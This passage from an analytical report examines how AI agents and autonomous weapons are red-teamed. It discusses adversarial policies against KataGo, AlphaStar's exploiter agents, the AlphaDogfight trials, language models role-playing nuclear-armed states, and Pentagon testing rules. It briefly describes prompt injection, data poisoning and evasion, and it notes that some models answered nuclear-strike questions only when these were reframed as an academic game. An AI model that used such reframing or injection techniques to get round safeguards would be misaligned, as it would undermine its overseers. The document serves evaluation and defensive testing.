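It is less certain that self-play caused the weakness. KataGo's developer had suspected the type of network, which may learn a shortcut for judging whether a group of stones is safe. A commenter in the online discussion *Go has been un-solved* adds that such a shortcut would be right in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would rarely correct it. Because a different type of network failed too, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely remaining cause, without ruling out a wider problem with neural networks. Both explanations could be true, because self-play could be why the cases where the shortcut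 fails were so rare in training.

Later research on other games and systems mostly agrees. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), agents trained to exploit the four strongest agents tested won about 100% of Pokémon battles against each. One of the four had beaten a player good enough to qualify for the world championships, but strong humans could also adapt and win after enough consecutive games. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested an existing defence that retrains the agent under attack. The defence worked against a single attacker whose behaviour the defender already knew, but failed when the researchers retrained the attackers and changed their number.

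*GPT-Red* (2026) gives more hopeful results for language models. The attack was *prompt injection*, in which someone hides hostile instructions in text that the model reads. Models trained against attackers that kept learning became robust faster and ended up more robust than models trained against fixed attackers. The researchers measured this on tests kept out of training, which is good evidence that the robustness extends beyond the attacks used in training. The Go results suggest also training a new attacker against the finished model, since a defence that passes the existing tests may still fail against a new attacker.

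In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), Red and Blue are coding agents that write programs to attack and defend simulated robots. The rules let Red send messages through a robot's internal software but forbid it to tamper with the simulator or the referee. This constraint is sensible because hacking the referee would reveal nothing about robots. But Red starts with access to the internal software, so the results cannot show how hard it would be to break in.

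### Mixed populations and exploiting agents

A training program can also widen an agent's experience by giving it opponents that are not copies of itself. The best-known example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why plain self-play was not enough. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first builds aircraft because it cannot yet use them well, so it is unlikely ever to discover how good they are.

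Their first remedy was to start every agent from records of human games. They then trained a league of agents for 44 days. The three main agents had to beat every opponent, and practised most against those that beat them most often. Three "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents. According to Google DeepMind (2019), exploiters were meant to expose the main agents' flaws rather than to win as often as possible against all opponents. Six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The program periodically reset all the exploiters to an early state, which made them more likely to find different attacks.

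Smaller experiments showed what each part contributed. Plain self-play earned almost as high a rating as a mixture of self-play and practice against past opponents (1,519 versus 1,540). But it lost the ability to beat some of its own past versions, and its win rate against the one it did worst against averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the other methods. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824, a gap at which the higher-rated player would normally win about 84% of games.

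AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. It played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents could not study it. Vinyals and colleagues noted that their tests did not directly measure how it would perform under repeated play.

AlphaStar turned out to be weaker against unusual tactics. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, found published replays in which it lost easily to the "cannon rush", where a player builds gun towers beside the enemy's base at the start of the game. They thought this was partly because AlphaStar rarely scouted its opponent. When they rebuilt the league themselves, the exploiters gradually lost the ability to find weaknesses as the main agent improved, so its strongest version was tested least thoroughly.

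Huang and colleagues gave some exploiters specific strategies to try, including ones that the main agent had hardly explored, and rewarded their agents for useful scouting. The resulting agent won 35 of 65 games against four professionals, three of whom played it 20 times each. This is a better test than AlphaStar's because the professionals had time to learn the agent's habits, though it did not include opposing agents trained to exploit them.

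Newer work supports mixed populations but also shows their drawbacks. In a fighting game, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared five training methods and found that a league and another population method did best. The league needed about 700 million training steps, compared with 250 million for the other population method. For small drones that chase each other, *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) likewise used a growing pool of opponents, some with hand-written rules, because training against one opponent tends to make an agent forget what it learned or cycle through the same strategies. *DiffFP* (2025) cites diminishing returns as populations grow.

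Even a large population of agents can find only the attacks that the simulation allows. If drones from the nearby town are not in the simulation, no exploiting agent will launch them at Blue's air base. Self-play also looks for one robust way of playing. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) points out that it does not look for every way to beat a given opponent, which is closer to what a tester wants.

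A population also need not contain anything like the particular enemy Blue expects. The chess program in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) plays a version of chess with hidden pieces at a superhuman level. It plays as if its opponent were nearly perfect, without trying to model the actual one. Using such a program as Red would resemble the approach of the US Navy's submarine analysts, who asked what any competent enemy could do. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) instead adds deliberately flawed players to a poker agent's training, so that the agent learns to exploit their mistakes. This prepares the agent for the flaws its designers thought of, but a real enemy may have others.

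### Dogfights in simulation and in the air

Military agents have faced narrower opposition than AlphaStar did. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to see whether software could learn to dogfight. Eight teams, from a small start-up to Lockheed Martin, built agents to fly one simulated F-16 fighter against another.

APL supplied the early opponents. One flew straight and level and did not react to anything. Another recognised the state of the fight and followed a script, for instance braking hard when an enemy closed in from behind. The best had learned by self-play without human input, so when APL labelled it a simulation of an expert pilot, the label can only have described its skill.

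APL also gave the teams its agents before the first event so that the teams could train against them. This was a reasonable way to speed up development, but it means the early results partly measured how well each team had prepared for opponents it already knew.

In the August 2020 final, an agent from Heron Systems beat the other teams and then met an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who flew with a virtual-reality headset. Heron's agent won 5–0, mostly with accurate head-on gun attacks as the aircraft first met. In the last fight, Banger survived the early passes by turning out of the plane of the fight, but he still lost. The result was impressive, but an agent that won only 55% of such fights would still go 5–0 about one time in twenty. Banger had also only just begun to try a different style.

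The rules suited Heron's tactics. Each agent received exact data on the enemy's position, speed and attitude, with no sensor errors. DeMay and colleagues called this "perfect state information" unrealistic. Nobody fired any bullets. An aircraft took damage whenever it was inside a cone 2 degrees wide in front of its enemy's nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was:

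(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

An attack from 500 feet therefore did five times as much damage as one from 2,500 feet. *AI Versus Ace* adds that pilots could use only nose guns and that agents could not learn during the tournament. (It also reports that Heron's agent had flown 4 billion dogfights, equivalent to 12 years. That would leave less than a tenth of a second for each, so the figure probably counts steps of the simulation.)

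Pope and colleagues found that rounding differences between two types of processor were sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The differences were about one part in a million, much smaller than the errors in real sensors. The team fixed the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places.

DARPA next flew similar software in the X-62A, an F-16 modified for research. In the first flights, the enemies and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board (DARPA 2023). The team found some differences from the simulation but no major problems. In September 2023, the X-62A first flew against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reported more than 100,000 lines of software changes in less than a year.

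The Debrief quotes an officer of the Air Force's test pilot school on how the team made these fights safe. They began with defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, and only then flew nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, the aircraft were little more than a second from meeting.

Under the AlphaDogfight formula, an attack from 2,000 feet does only 40% as much damage as one from 500 feet. By that measure, the flights left out the part of a head-on attack where the simulated guns were most effective. Even so, nobody should ask test pilots to fly closer to improve the experiment.

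| Event | Opponent | Main restrictions | What the results cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two AlphaDogfight trials | APL's software agents | Simulation; teams had the opponents in advance | Skill against known opponents |
| AlphaDogfight final | APL's agents, other teams' agents and one human pilot | One against one; guns only; exact data on the enemy | Close combat under those rules |
| First X-62A flights | Simulated aircraft | Simulated weapons; safety pilot on board | Control of a real aircraft against a software enemy |
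| X-62A flights from September 2023 | A human pilot in an F-16 | Within visual range; gradual safety steps | Safe manoeuvring near a real opponent |

DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) described the last of these as the first in-air tests of their kind. The tests continued in 2024 and are good evidence that software can manoeuvre safely around a human opponent at high speed. None of these events set the software against an enemy who could jam its sensors, bring a second aircraft, fire missiles from a distance or study its habits for a month.

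### Language models as enemy leaders

Language models learn about many armies and governments, but only from the enormous collections of text they are trained on. A model can play a foreign president in a war game after a few sentences of instruction, which makes it tempting to use one as Red.

An early study by Rivera and colleagues created eight "nation agents" with distinct identities and histories, and tested five language models in the role. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Rivera's team found all five models prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons, with no predictable pattern.

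Other studies have compared models with people. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) summarises a study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same war game between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their choices. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared six models with human participants over two rounds of several crises. Both the models and the humans tended to escalate in the second round, and the humans escalated more than some models and less than others.

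These comparisons show whether a model behaves like the people in the study, not whether it behaves like the Chinese leadership. If American experts engage in mirror-imaging, a model that matches them perfectly will make the same mistakes.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had models lead opposing states through simulated nuclear crises. On a scale where 1,000 was all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Real leaders also respond to deadlines, as Red did in 2002, so it is plausible that a deadline would increase escalation. But the increase is so large that a scenario writer can turn a cautious enemy into a reckless one by adding a deadline.

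The models sometimes reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew. Payne suggests that training may have made conceding hard for them, or that they treated any concession as a disaster for their reputation. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, so a Red that never backs down could not have reproduced the end of that crisis.

#### Changing the country

A good Red should act differently when it plays a different country, and models do. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites earlier work finding that their advice depends on which state is acting. In a test built on United Nations Security Council records, they generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia. But it is hard to know where the difference comes from. A model trained mostly on critical accounts of Russia might play Russia as its critics describe it, and they may or may not be right about how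 Moscow makes decisions.

Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) shows that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, even though the country and scenario stayed the same. Two invented nations, Alpha and Beta, compete for an invented resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so it can launch without fear of retaliation. Each time, the model reads the same nine rounds of rising tension and decides what to do in the tenth.

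Alpha was no more Japanese in one version than in the other. The most likely explanation is that Japanese text about nuclear weapons has a different tone, which would make the decision a product of the model's training data. The experiment does not prove this, since models may reason differently in different languages. Either way, an exercise's result should not depend on the language its staff write in.

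Researchers can remove real countries from the scenario. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) used six fictional nations and kept them anonymous to avoid bias. But the models received a description of each nation at every turn, and these descriptions were central to the models' behavior. This replaces the model's picture of a country with the scenario writer's, much like the persona that control wrote for Red's commander in 2002.

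A Chinese model would not necessarily play China more realistically than a Western one, because a company's chatbot does not represent its country's government. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) ran eight models through a dispute over Greenland and found that the Chinese ones escalated in systematically different ways from the Western ones. This could reflect Chinese writing about international affairs, or just how the companies trained their products. All eight models also became more escalatory when the researchers primed them with coercion, and framing the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation.

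Safety training can also restrict a software Red. When Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, and all nine took part only when the question was framed as a move in an academic game. A refusal is visible, but if the same training makes a model avoid certain attacks without saying so, an investigator will find no order restricting Red in control's log.

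The evidence so far suggests that these models reproduce the portrayal of an enemy found in their training data, though the wording of the scenario can change it considerably. That portrayal may be accurate in places, because the data include much good scholarship and many leaders' own words. The portrayal is difficult to check against history, since the training data probably include, for example, how the Cuban missile crisis ended. A fairer test would ask a model to predict a government's decisions before they happen. The test would repeat each question many times and in several wordings, because the simulated war can unfold differently even when the same prompt is run again.

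## What official rules require of tests against an adversary

The main American rule on testing autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human help once an operator has activated it. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The same standard applies to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

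A scripted opponent seems to fall short of this standard. How far short depends on what the standard's terms mean, and the directive defines few of them.

### The wording of Directive 3000.09

The weapon must "function as anticipated", so somebody has to predict what it will do. The glossary lists jamming, decoys and other enemy countermeasures among the causes of failure. If the weapon mistakes an inflatable tank for a real one, it has failed, even if its software ran as intended.

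However, the directive is mainly concerned with one kind of failure, *unintended engagements* (attacks on people or objects that nobody meant to attack). It treats minimising failure as reducing these to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. A tester who is short of time might therefore look for tricks that make the weapon hit the wrong thing before looking for tricks that make it miss.

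The requirement for "sufficient confidence" sets no numerical threshold. If a weapon succeeds in 59 out of 59 trials, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time. But this holds only under conditions like those in the trials, and an adaptive enemy will look for conditions the trials did not cover.

The glossary does not define "adaptive". An enemy can adapt during a fight, as a pilot does by turning away from an attack. It can also adapt between fights, after studying its losses, or over several years by buying better jammers. An afternoon's test covers only the first kind unless Red has studied the weapon beforehand. The directive does not say whether Red may do that, or whether testers should assume the enemy has captured one of the weapons.

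The countermeasures must be "realistic and practicable", which limits Red. An engineer can usually judge whether a countermeasure is practicable, meaning that an enemy has the money and skill to use it. "Realistic" is harder to judge because it could cover everything a real enemy might do, or only what intelligence analysts expect. In the earlier air base example, barring the drones from the nearby town would violate the standard on the first reading but meet it on the second.

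The directive also doesn't specify who plays the adversary, whom those people answer to, or whether anyone may overrule them during a test. Some vagueness is sensible because the rule has to cover both torpedoes and drone swarms, but it means that how demanding the standard is depends on the people who interpret it.

### What the reviewers have to check

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. The exceptions include human-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects.

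At the first review, officials verify that there are plans to test the weapon in realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions". At the second, they verify that the tests assess its performance in those conditions. Neither check includes the word "adaptive". Testers could probably satisfy both by running through enemy actions in a fixed order, although the directive's general standard requires more.

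At the second review, the tests must also "have demonstrated" that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is the directive's main provision for an enemy who adapts after the weapon is in service. Its value depends on how quickly engineers can fix each weakness compared with how often the enemy finds a new one. Suppose an enemy finds a new trick every 30 days. If engineers take 10 days to fix each one, the weapon is vulnerable a third of the time, and if they take 30 days, it is always vulnerable.

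In the Go experiments, KataGo learned to stop each known attack but kept losing to retrained attackers, so quick fixes may not be enough. The directive requires tests after each change, mainly to check that it has not degraded critical safety features. These tests could easily miss a new weakness that only an opponent searching for one would find.

A modified weapon needs a new senior review if officials expect countermeasures substantially different from those they considered before. An unmodified weapon does not need one, even if the enemy has invented a new countermeasure. The service that owns it only has to watch for changes that call for more testing.

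The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the testing standard, so that standard should still apply, but the three officials would no longer check whether anyone had met it.

An enemy's reaction can change which rules apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide. An attack on a particular formation counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. But if the drones must now determine without human input which tanks belonged to the formation, they are behaving more like autonomous weapons. Tanks under attack would obviously scatter,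 but a test in which they stay parked won't reveal this problem.

The directive covers only weapon systems, so it may exclude some of the software that recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. This matters for testing because an enemy may find it easier to feed that software false information than to defeat the drones it directs.

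### Withheld data and an opponent that reacts

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has much of the responsibility for interpreting the standard. The director sets standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes, and judges whether the weapons the office oversees have met those standards. The director answers to the defense secretary, not to the services that buy the weapons.

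In December 2024 the office issued the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for systems that use AI. It is much more detailed than the directive, but most of the detail concerns data.

Developers train a model on one set of data and adjust it with a second. They share a third with the testers, so that both sides evaluate the model in the same way. The testers keep a fourth set, the *independent test data*, to themselves. None of its examples appear in the other three sets, and some must be unlike anything in the training data.

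Withholding test data prevents developers from preparing a system for the exact test it will face. The AlphaDogfight teams, by contrast, received some of their opponents in advance. Withheld data, like a scripted target, also allow a fair comparison between two versions of a system.

But the data cannot react as an enemy can. Suppose a drone that identifies armoured vehicles is tested on 10,000 pictures the testers have kept back, and it gets 99% of them right. Fifty of the pictures show vehicles under a certain kind of netting, and the drone gets 40 of those wrong. An enemy who discovers this will put the netting on every vehicle, and the drone's accuracy will fall to 20%.

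A careful tester could find this weakness by looking at the worst results instead of the average. But if the enemy invents the netting after seeing the drone in action, none of the 10,000 pictures will show it. The manual tells testers to build the independent data from existing scenarios, such as those used for defence planning. A scenario that is older than the weapon cannot include tactics that someone later devised to defeat it.

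Pictures also leave out the sequence of a fight. A drone sees the same next picture whether it turns left or right, but an opponent would respond differently to each turn and might be trying to provoke one of them.

The manual comes closer to requiring an opponent that reacts in its rules for live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do. These tests must include "counter-AI techniques", such as data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and evasion (deceiving a finished model). They must also cover interrogation and extraction (ways of getting information out of a system). An attacker could combine these techniques by querying a system to learn how it responds, then using the answers to deceive it.

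Testers are also supposed to get access to the developers' models, including the trained parameters. Researchers needed roughly the same access to train agents that exploited KataGo's weaknesses. But the manual does not instruct testers to build such an agent, specify how long they should search for weaknesses, or require a new search after the developers fix the first ones. A tester who tried only three known tricks might be able to record evasion as tested.

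Testers can use simulations for conditions that are rare or dangerous. Under the manual, they should focus on how faithfully a simulation represents the American system and the environment when checking its accuracy. That passage does not mention the enemy, although a separate manual covers checking simulations in general.

### The systems that the manual leaves out

The manual focuses on *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answers. It explicitly excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), generative AI and other advanced types, which the office planned to add once it had mature procedures for testing them.

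This makes technical sense because an agent trained by reinforcement learning chooses actions that change what it sees next, so nobody can prepare the whole test in advance. For a model that identifies tanks in pictures, testers can collect the pictures beforehand and mark the model's responses, because each picture has a right answer.

But the exclusion covers most of the software described in the previous section. The simulated fighter pilots and AlphaStar learned by reinforcement learning, and the language models that played presidents are generative AI. Testing against a reacting opponent matters most for these systems, because tests on withheld data reveal so little about them. A weapon that learned to fight by self-play would still have to meet the directive's standard, but this manual has no procedures for testing it. A 2025 Pentagon guidebook suggests further testing methods.

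### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, it required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The 2023 text had replaced one from 2012, so annual reviews would be a large change. They could help if officials used them to add countermeasures that enemies had recently adopted.

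A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked how the Pentagon would prevent foreign manipulation of weapons it fielded hastily.

He worried about an enemy who wants an American weapon to work, but against the wrong target. If a foreign government tricked a drone into killing civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases to American forces. Testers who assume that every enemy only wants to survive the drone's attack will not test for this. A test that covers this case should award Red points when the drone successfully fires at a civilian target, such as a bus.

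Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less concerned. He told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders don't want to use weapons that fail, but that protects them best against failures they have seen or can imagine. People used KataGo, for example, for years without exploiting its weaknesses.

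The 90 days ended on 3 September. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending, and no new text appears to have been published by early December. The Pentagon may have finished the update without publishing it. Members of Congress could know more, because an earlier law requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The 2023 wording remains the latest public standard, and outsiders cannot yet say what a new version would require of the adversary.

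### Putting the standard into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put part of that wording into law. It finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough to minimise failures.

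This matches a shorter version of the standard that appears later in the directive, without the phrase about realistic and practicable countermeasures. Dropping the phrase would remove one excuse for restricting Red, but also a reasonable protection against Red giving itself impossible weapons. A law would mainly stop the Pentagon from abandoning the standard on its own, and would not settle who plays the adversary.

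The House bill would instead give the Pentagon a year to update its own policy and specify in more detail which commanders are responsible for the use of force. This would leave the Pentagon more discretion than the Senate draft. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate draft does not directly address the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether waivers would still be allowed.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, while the Senate text was still the committee's version. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, so the Senate's wording on adaptive adversaries remained a proposal.

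### A smaller test office

The Senate committee would give this duty to an office that the administration is shrinking. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, has already examined the effect of staff cuts. Scanlon reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) that these cuts meant weapons reached troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability.

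An undocumented shortfall is especially dangerous when an enemy is looking for weaknesses. If testers document that a drone loses its way under a certain kind of jamming, its operators can avoid using it where they expect that jamming. Otherwise, the enemy may discover the weakness before the operators do.

The Pentagon has also stopped publishing its weapons test reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon says the cuts to the test office will save money, while critics warn of costly mistakes. Public reports can let outsiders ask how freely Red was allowed to act, though they do not make a test better. The dispute over Millennium Challenge 2002 would be much harder to judge if Van Riper's report and the command's final report had stayed secret.

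The office remains legally independent of the services, but it still needs staff to do the work. Building an adaptive opponent takes time, and someone has to check whether its successes would work in reality. With fewer staff, the office may have to accept more of what the developers' own testers report. A scripted target will also look more attractive because it is cheaper.

### Fielding weapons sooner

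Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 memorandum that "Speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone projects. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that its mission includes supplying cheap unmanned systems in large numbers.

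One reasonable argument for fielding weapons sooner is that adversaries adapt. If a drone spends three years in testing, the enemy will have changed by the time it arrives. Troops who use it sooner will see what the real enemy does, which no red team can reproduce exactly, and engineers can then update the software. Senator Mike Rounds made a related point when he told NOTUS that new technology can make a policy outdated within six months.

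This works best if the enemy reveals its countermeasures early and one at a time. A patient enemy might find a weakness, keep it secret and exploit it only in an important battle.

Large numbers of identical drones make this more dangerous. Suppose the military buys 10,000. If each has a separate 5% chance of failing, about 500 will fail, and a commander can plan for that by sending a few more. If instead there is a 5% chance that the enemy has found a trick that works on every drone, the average loss is still 500, but the military could lose all 10,000 on the same day. Ordinary reliability tests can measure the first risk, but finding the second takes a tester who is trying to defeat the drone and has no stake in its passing.

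The Senate draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would help the military learn from weapons already in use. The record would be less useful when the cause of a failure is unclear. When a drone doesn't come back, its operators may not be able to tell whether a part broke or the enemy has learned how to bring it down.

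## Designing tests in which the opposing force can adapt

Testers need an adaptive opponent to find a trick that would defeat every drone, but they need repeated trials to measure how well the drone works. They can get both by running the test in phases, first against a scripted Red and then against a free one, and reporting the results separately. No official document describes the whole test. Some steps come from published guidance, and others are inferences from past failures, especially Millennium Challenge 2002.

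### The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook

The closest thing to official instructions is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers tests during a system's development. It includes machine learning in general, whereas the department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational tests, leaves out reinforcement learning.

In the guidebook's section on exploitable vulnerabilities, the Department of Defense says an enemy could jam or fake the data links an autonomous system relies on, or fool its machine-learning components with small, carefully chosen changes to their inputs. Often no human operator is watching to notice that something looks wrong. The department warns that a system can seem effective in early, tightly controlled tests and then fail in realistic ones. It also admits that testers have few proven techniques for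 finding these weaknesses.

One technique it recommends is *adversarial testing*, in which simulated enemy forces and software opponents probe the system for weak points, and testers work out how much each weakness would matter on a real mission. Testers should do this in cycles, using varied attacks and changing them as they learn more about the system. The department acknowledges that this costs money and wears out equipment, and that the testers' assumptions about the enemy may be wrong.

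It also recommends mixing three kinds of test. *Live* tests use real equipment in real places, *virtual* tests often have people operating simulated systems, and *constructive* tests use computer models for everything. A programme should begin with mostly constructive tests and bring in people and real equipment as the system matures. This suits an inventive Red, which can try hundreds of attacks on a computer and save expensive live trials for the most promising.

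All this is sensible, but the guidebook's section on adversarial testing does not specify whether Red chooses its own attacks, how long it may study the system, whom it answers to or who may overrule it. The omission is partly deliberate, since the guidebook is not a directive and leaves out organisational roles. Its methods are also optional. A developer could therefore run the same five attacks on its own product every month, with slight variations, and fairly call this adversarial testing.

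More guidance may come from SABER, a programme DARPA announced in January 2025 to develop ways of red-teaming AI for the battlefield (Sherman, 2025, *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems*). The Department of War now has a separate manual for cyber tests during development, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026).

### Six rules from Millennium Challenge 2002

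Anderson and Dilegge are more specific about who should run an event. They drew six rules from the exercise:

1. Don't combine a discussion-based wargame, an experiment and a live exercise, because nobody can analyse so many variables at once.
2. Don't let the people whose concept is on trial run the game. In 2002 they oversaw Blue, Red and control.
3. Don't let them do the analysis either.
4. Never claim that a single wargame has validated anything.
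5. Make a major wargame part of a programme that lasts at least a year, with smaller events beforehand to expose problems.
6. Be wary of contractors who work for the concept's developers, and of anyone who wants to use the event to promote a pet project.

Anderson and Dilegge write that the controllers restored Blue's fleet several times and took capabilities away from Red each time, until Blue could hold its own. The controllers had promised Red that the analysis would cover the earlier runs, but Anderson and Dilegge say it did not. Both worked on the red-team side, so their account needs the same caution as Van Riper's.

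They also say that the command broke all six rules, which is a little unfair in the case of the fifth. By their own account, the command held many preparatory events, including a rehearsal against a thinking Red force under Van Riper, but then ignored the results.

The fourth rule is too strict if taken literally. Anderson and Dilegge would reserve the word "validation" until after the war is won, which would give a general no basis for deciding whether to buy a drone. A test can support a claim about how the drone performs against the particular Red that took part. The sixth rule is hard to apply to autonomous systems, because the contractor's engineers may be the only people who understand the software. They could explain it to Red and repair it between trials, as long as other people run control and analyse the results.

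### From the claim to the free Red

Suppose the Army wants to buy a group of drones that guard a fuel depot and report intruders.

The testers first write down the claim they will test. It is easy to write requirements that contradict each other, as in the guidebook's example, where engineers require a robot arm to pick up a tool but not to touch any objects. For the drones, the claim might be that in at least 80% of raids they will report a party of four to ten people at least five minutes before it reaches the fuel tanks, even if the raiders have watched the drones for a week. The last condition matters most, because without it the drones could meet the claim by catching people who walk along a fixed route.

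This step has good support in published guidance. McCue warns against changing an experiment's goals afterwards to match what happened. The National Research Council's *Operational Test Design and Evaluation of the Interim Armored Vehicle*, a review of the Army's plans for testing the Stryker armoured vehicle, goes further and recommends drafting a mock evaluation report before the test, with graphs and provisional recommendations. The Army will find it harder to excuse a failure if it has already drafted the page explaining it.

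Next, the testers list what an enemy could feasibly do and decide which of these actions to forbid.

| Red's action | Feasible for an enemy? | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Approach from any direction at any hour | Yes | Allowed |
| Lure the drones away with a feint | Yes | Allowed |
| Hide body heat under special blankets | Perhaps | Allowed if Red can make the blankets |
| Shoot down a drone | Yes | Imitated by switching a drone off |
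| Jam satellite navigation | Yes | Forbidden because of nearby aircraft; tried only in simulation |

In its 2024 manual, the Department of Defense tells testers to define the full range of conditions a system may face and to collect evidence across all of it. This comes close to calling for a list of forbidden enemy actions, but the idea of such a list is an inference from Millennium Challenge, where control refused some of Red's requests only after play had begun. If control publishes the list beforehand, Red can object before the test begins, and readers of the final report will know which enemy actions, such as jamming, the live trials did not cover.

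In the scripted trials, which come third, role-players follow 40 fixed routes into the depot, and the testers count how often the drones report them in time. This is ordinary practice, but learning can distort the results. If the same guards operate first an old model of drone and then a new one, the new model may do better just because the guards have had practice. McCue advises testing the new equipment first, so that practice helps the old equipment instead. The National Research Council suggests alternating the teams between the two, or using separate groups of players.

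Meanwhile, a separate Red team watches the scripted trials and plans its own raids. It answers to neither the developer nor the drone programme's manager, and it may change its methods after every raid. The guidebook supports changing the attacks as testers learn. The case for giving Red this independence and freedom is inferred from the 2002 exercise, and the experiments with Go programs are a reason to give the team plenty of time.

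Control also has to decide what Red may see. The Defense Science Board pointed out that organisers can vary a red team's access to the system. One team could watch the drones from a hill, as real raiders might, while another reads the design documents. If only the second team finds a weakness, the Army knows it has to protect the documents.

The drones' software should stay the same during a phase. If engineers improve it after the twelfth raid, the later raids test a different system. Under the 2024 manual, test plans must at least state whether anyone trains the models during the test.

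### How a pooled rate hides a failure

The drones report the role-players in time in 38 of the 40 scripted trials. Against the free Red, they succeed in the first eight raids. Before the ninth, Red notices that the drones all fly towards any large source of heat. In the remaining twelve raids, two of Red's members light a fire by the north fence while the rest come in from the south, and the drones succeed in only three.

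| Phase | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted trials | 38 of 40 | 95% | 83–99% |
| Free Red before the feint | 8 of 8 | 100% | 63–100% |
| Free Red with the feint | 3 of 12 | 25% | 5–57% |
| Everything together | 49 of 60 | 82% | Not meaningful |

The pooled rate of 82% meets the Army's target of 80%, although the drones fail three times out of four once Red has found the feint. The developer could raise the pooled rate to 93% without changing the drones by running 400 scripted trials instead of 40, if the success rate in those trials stayed the same.

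The National Research Council advises against combining measures of effectiveness into one number and recommends reporting confidence intervals. Its advice against combining applies even more strongly to scripted and free phases, which it was not discussing, because testers choose how many trials of each kind to run. Confidence intervals also show what testers can conclude from a small sample. Twelve raids are too few to estimate the success rate against the feint precisely, but even the top of the interval, 57%, is well below the target.

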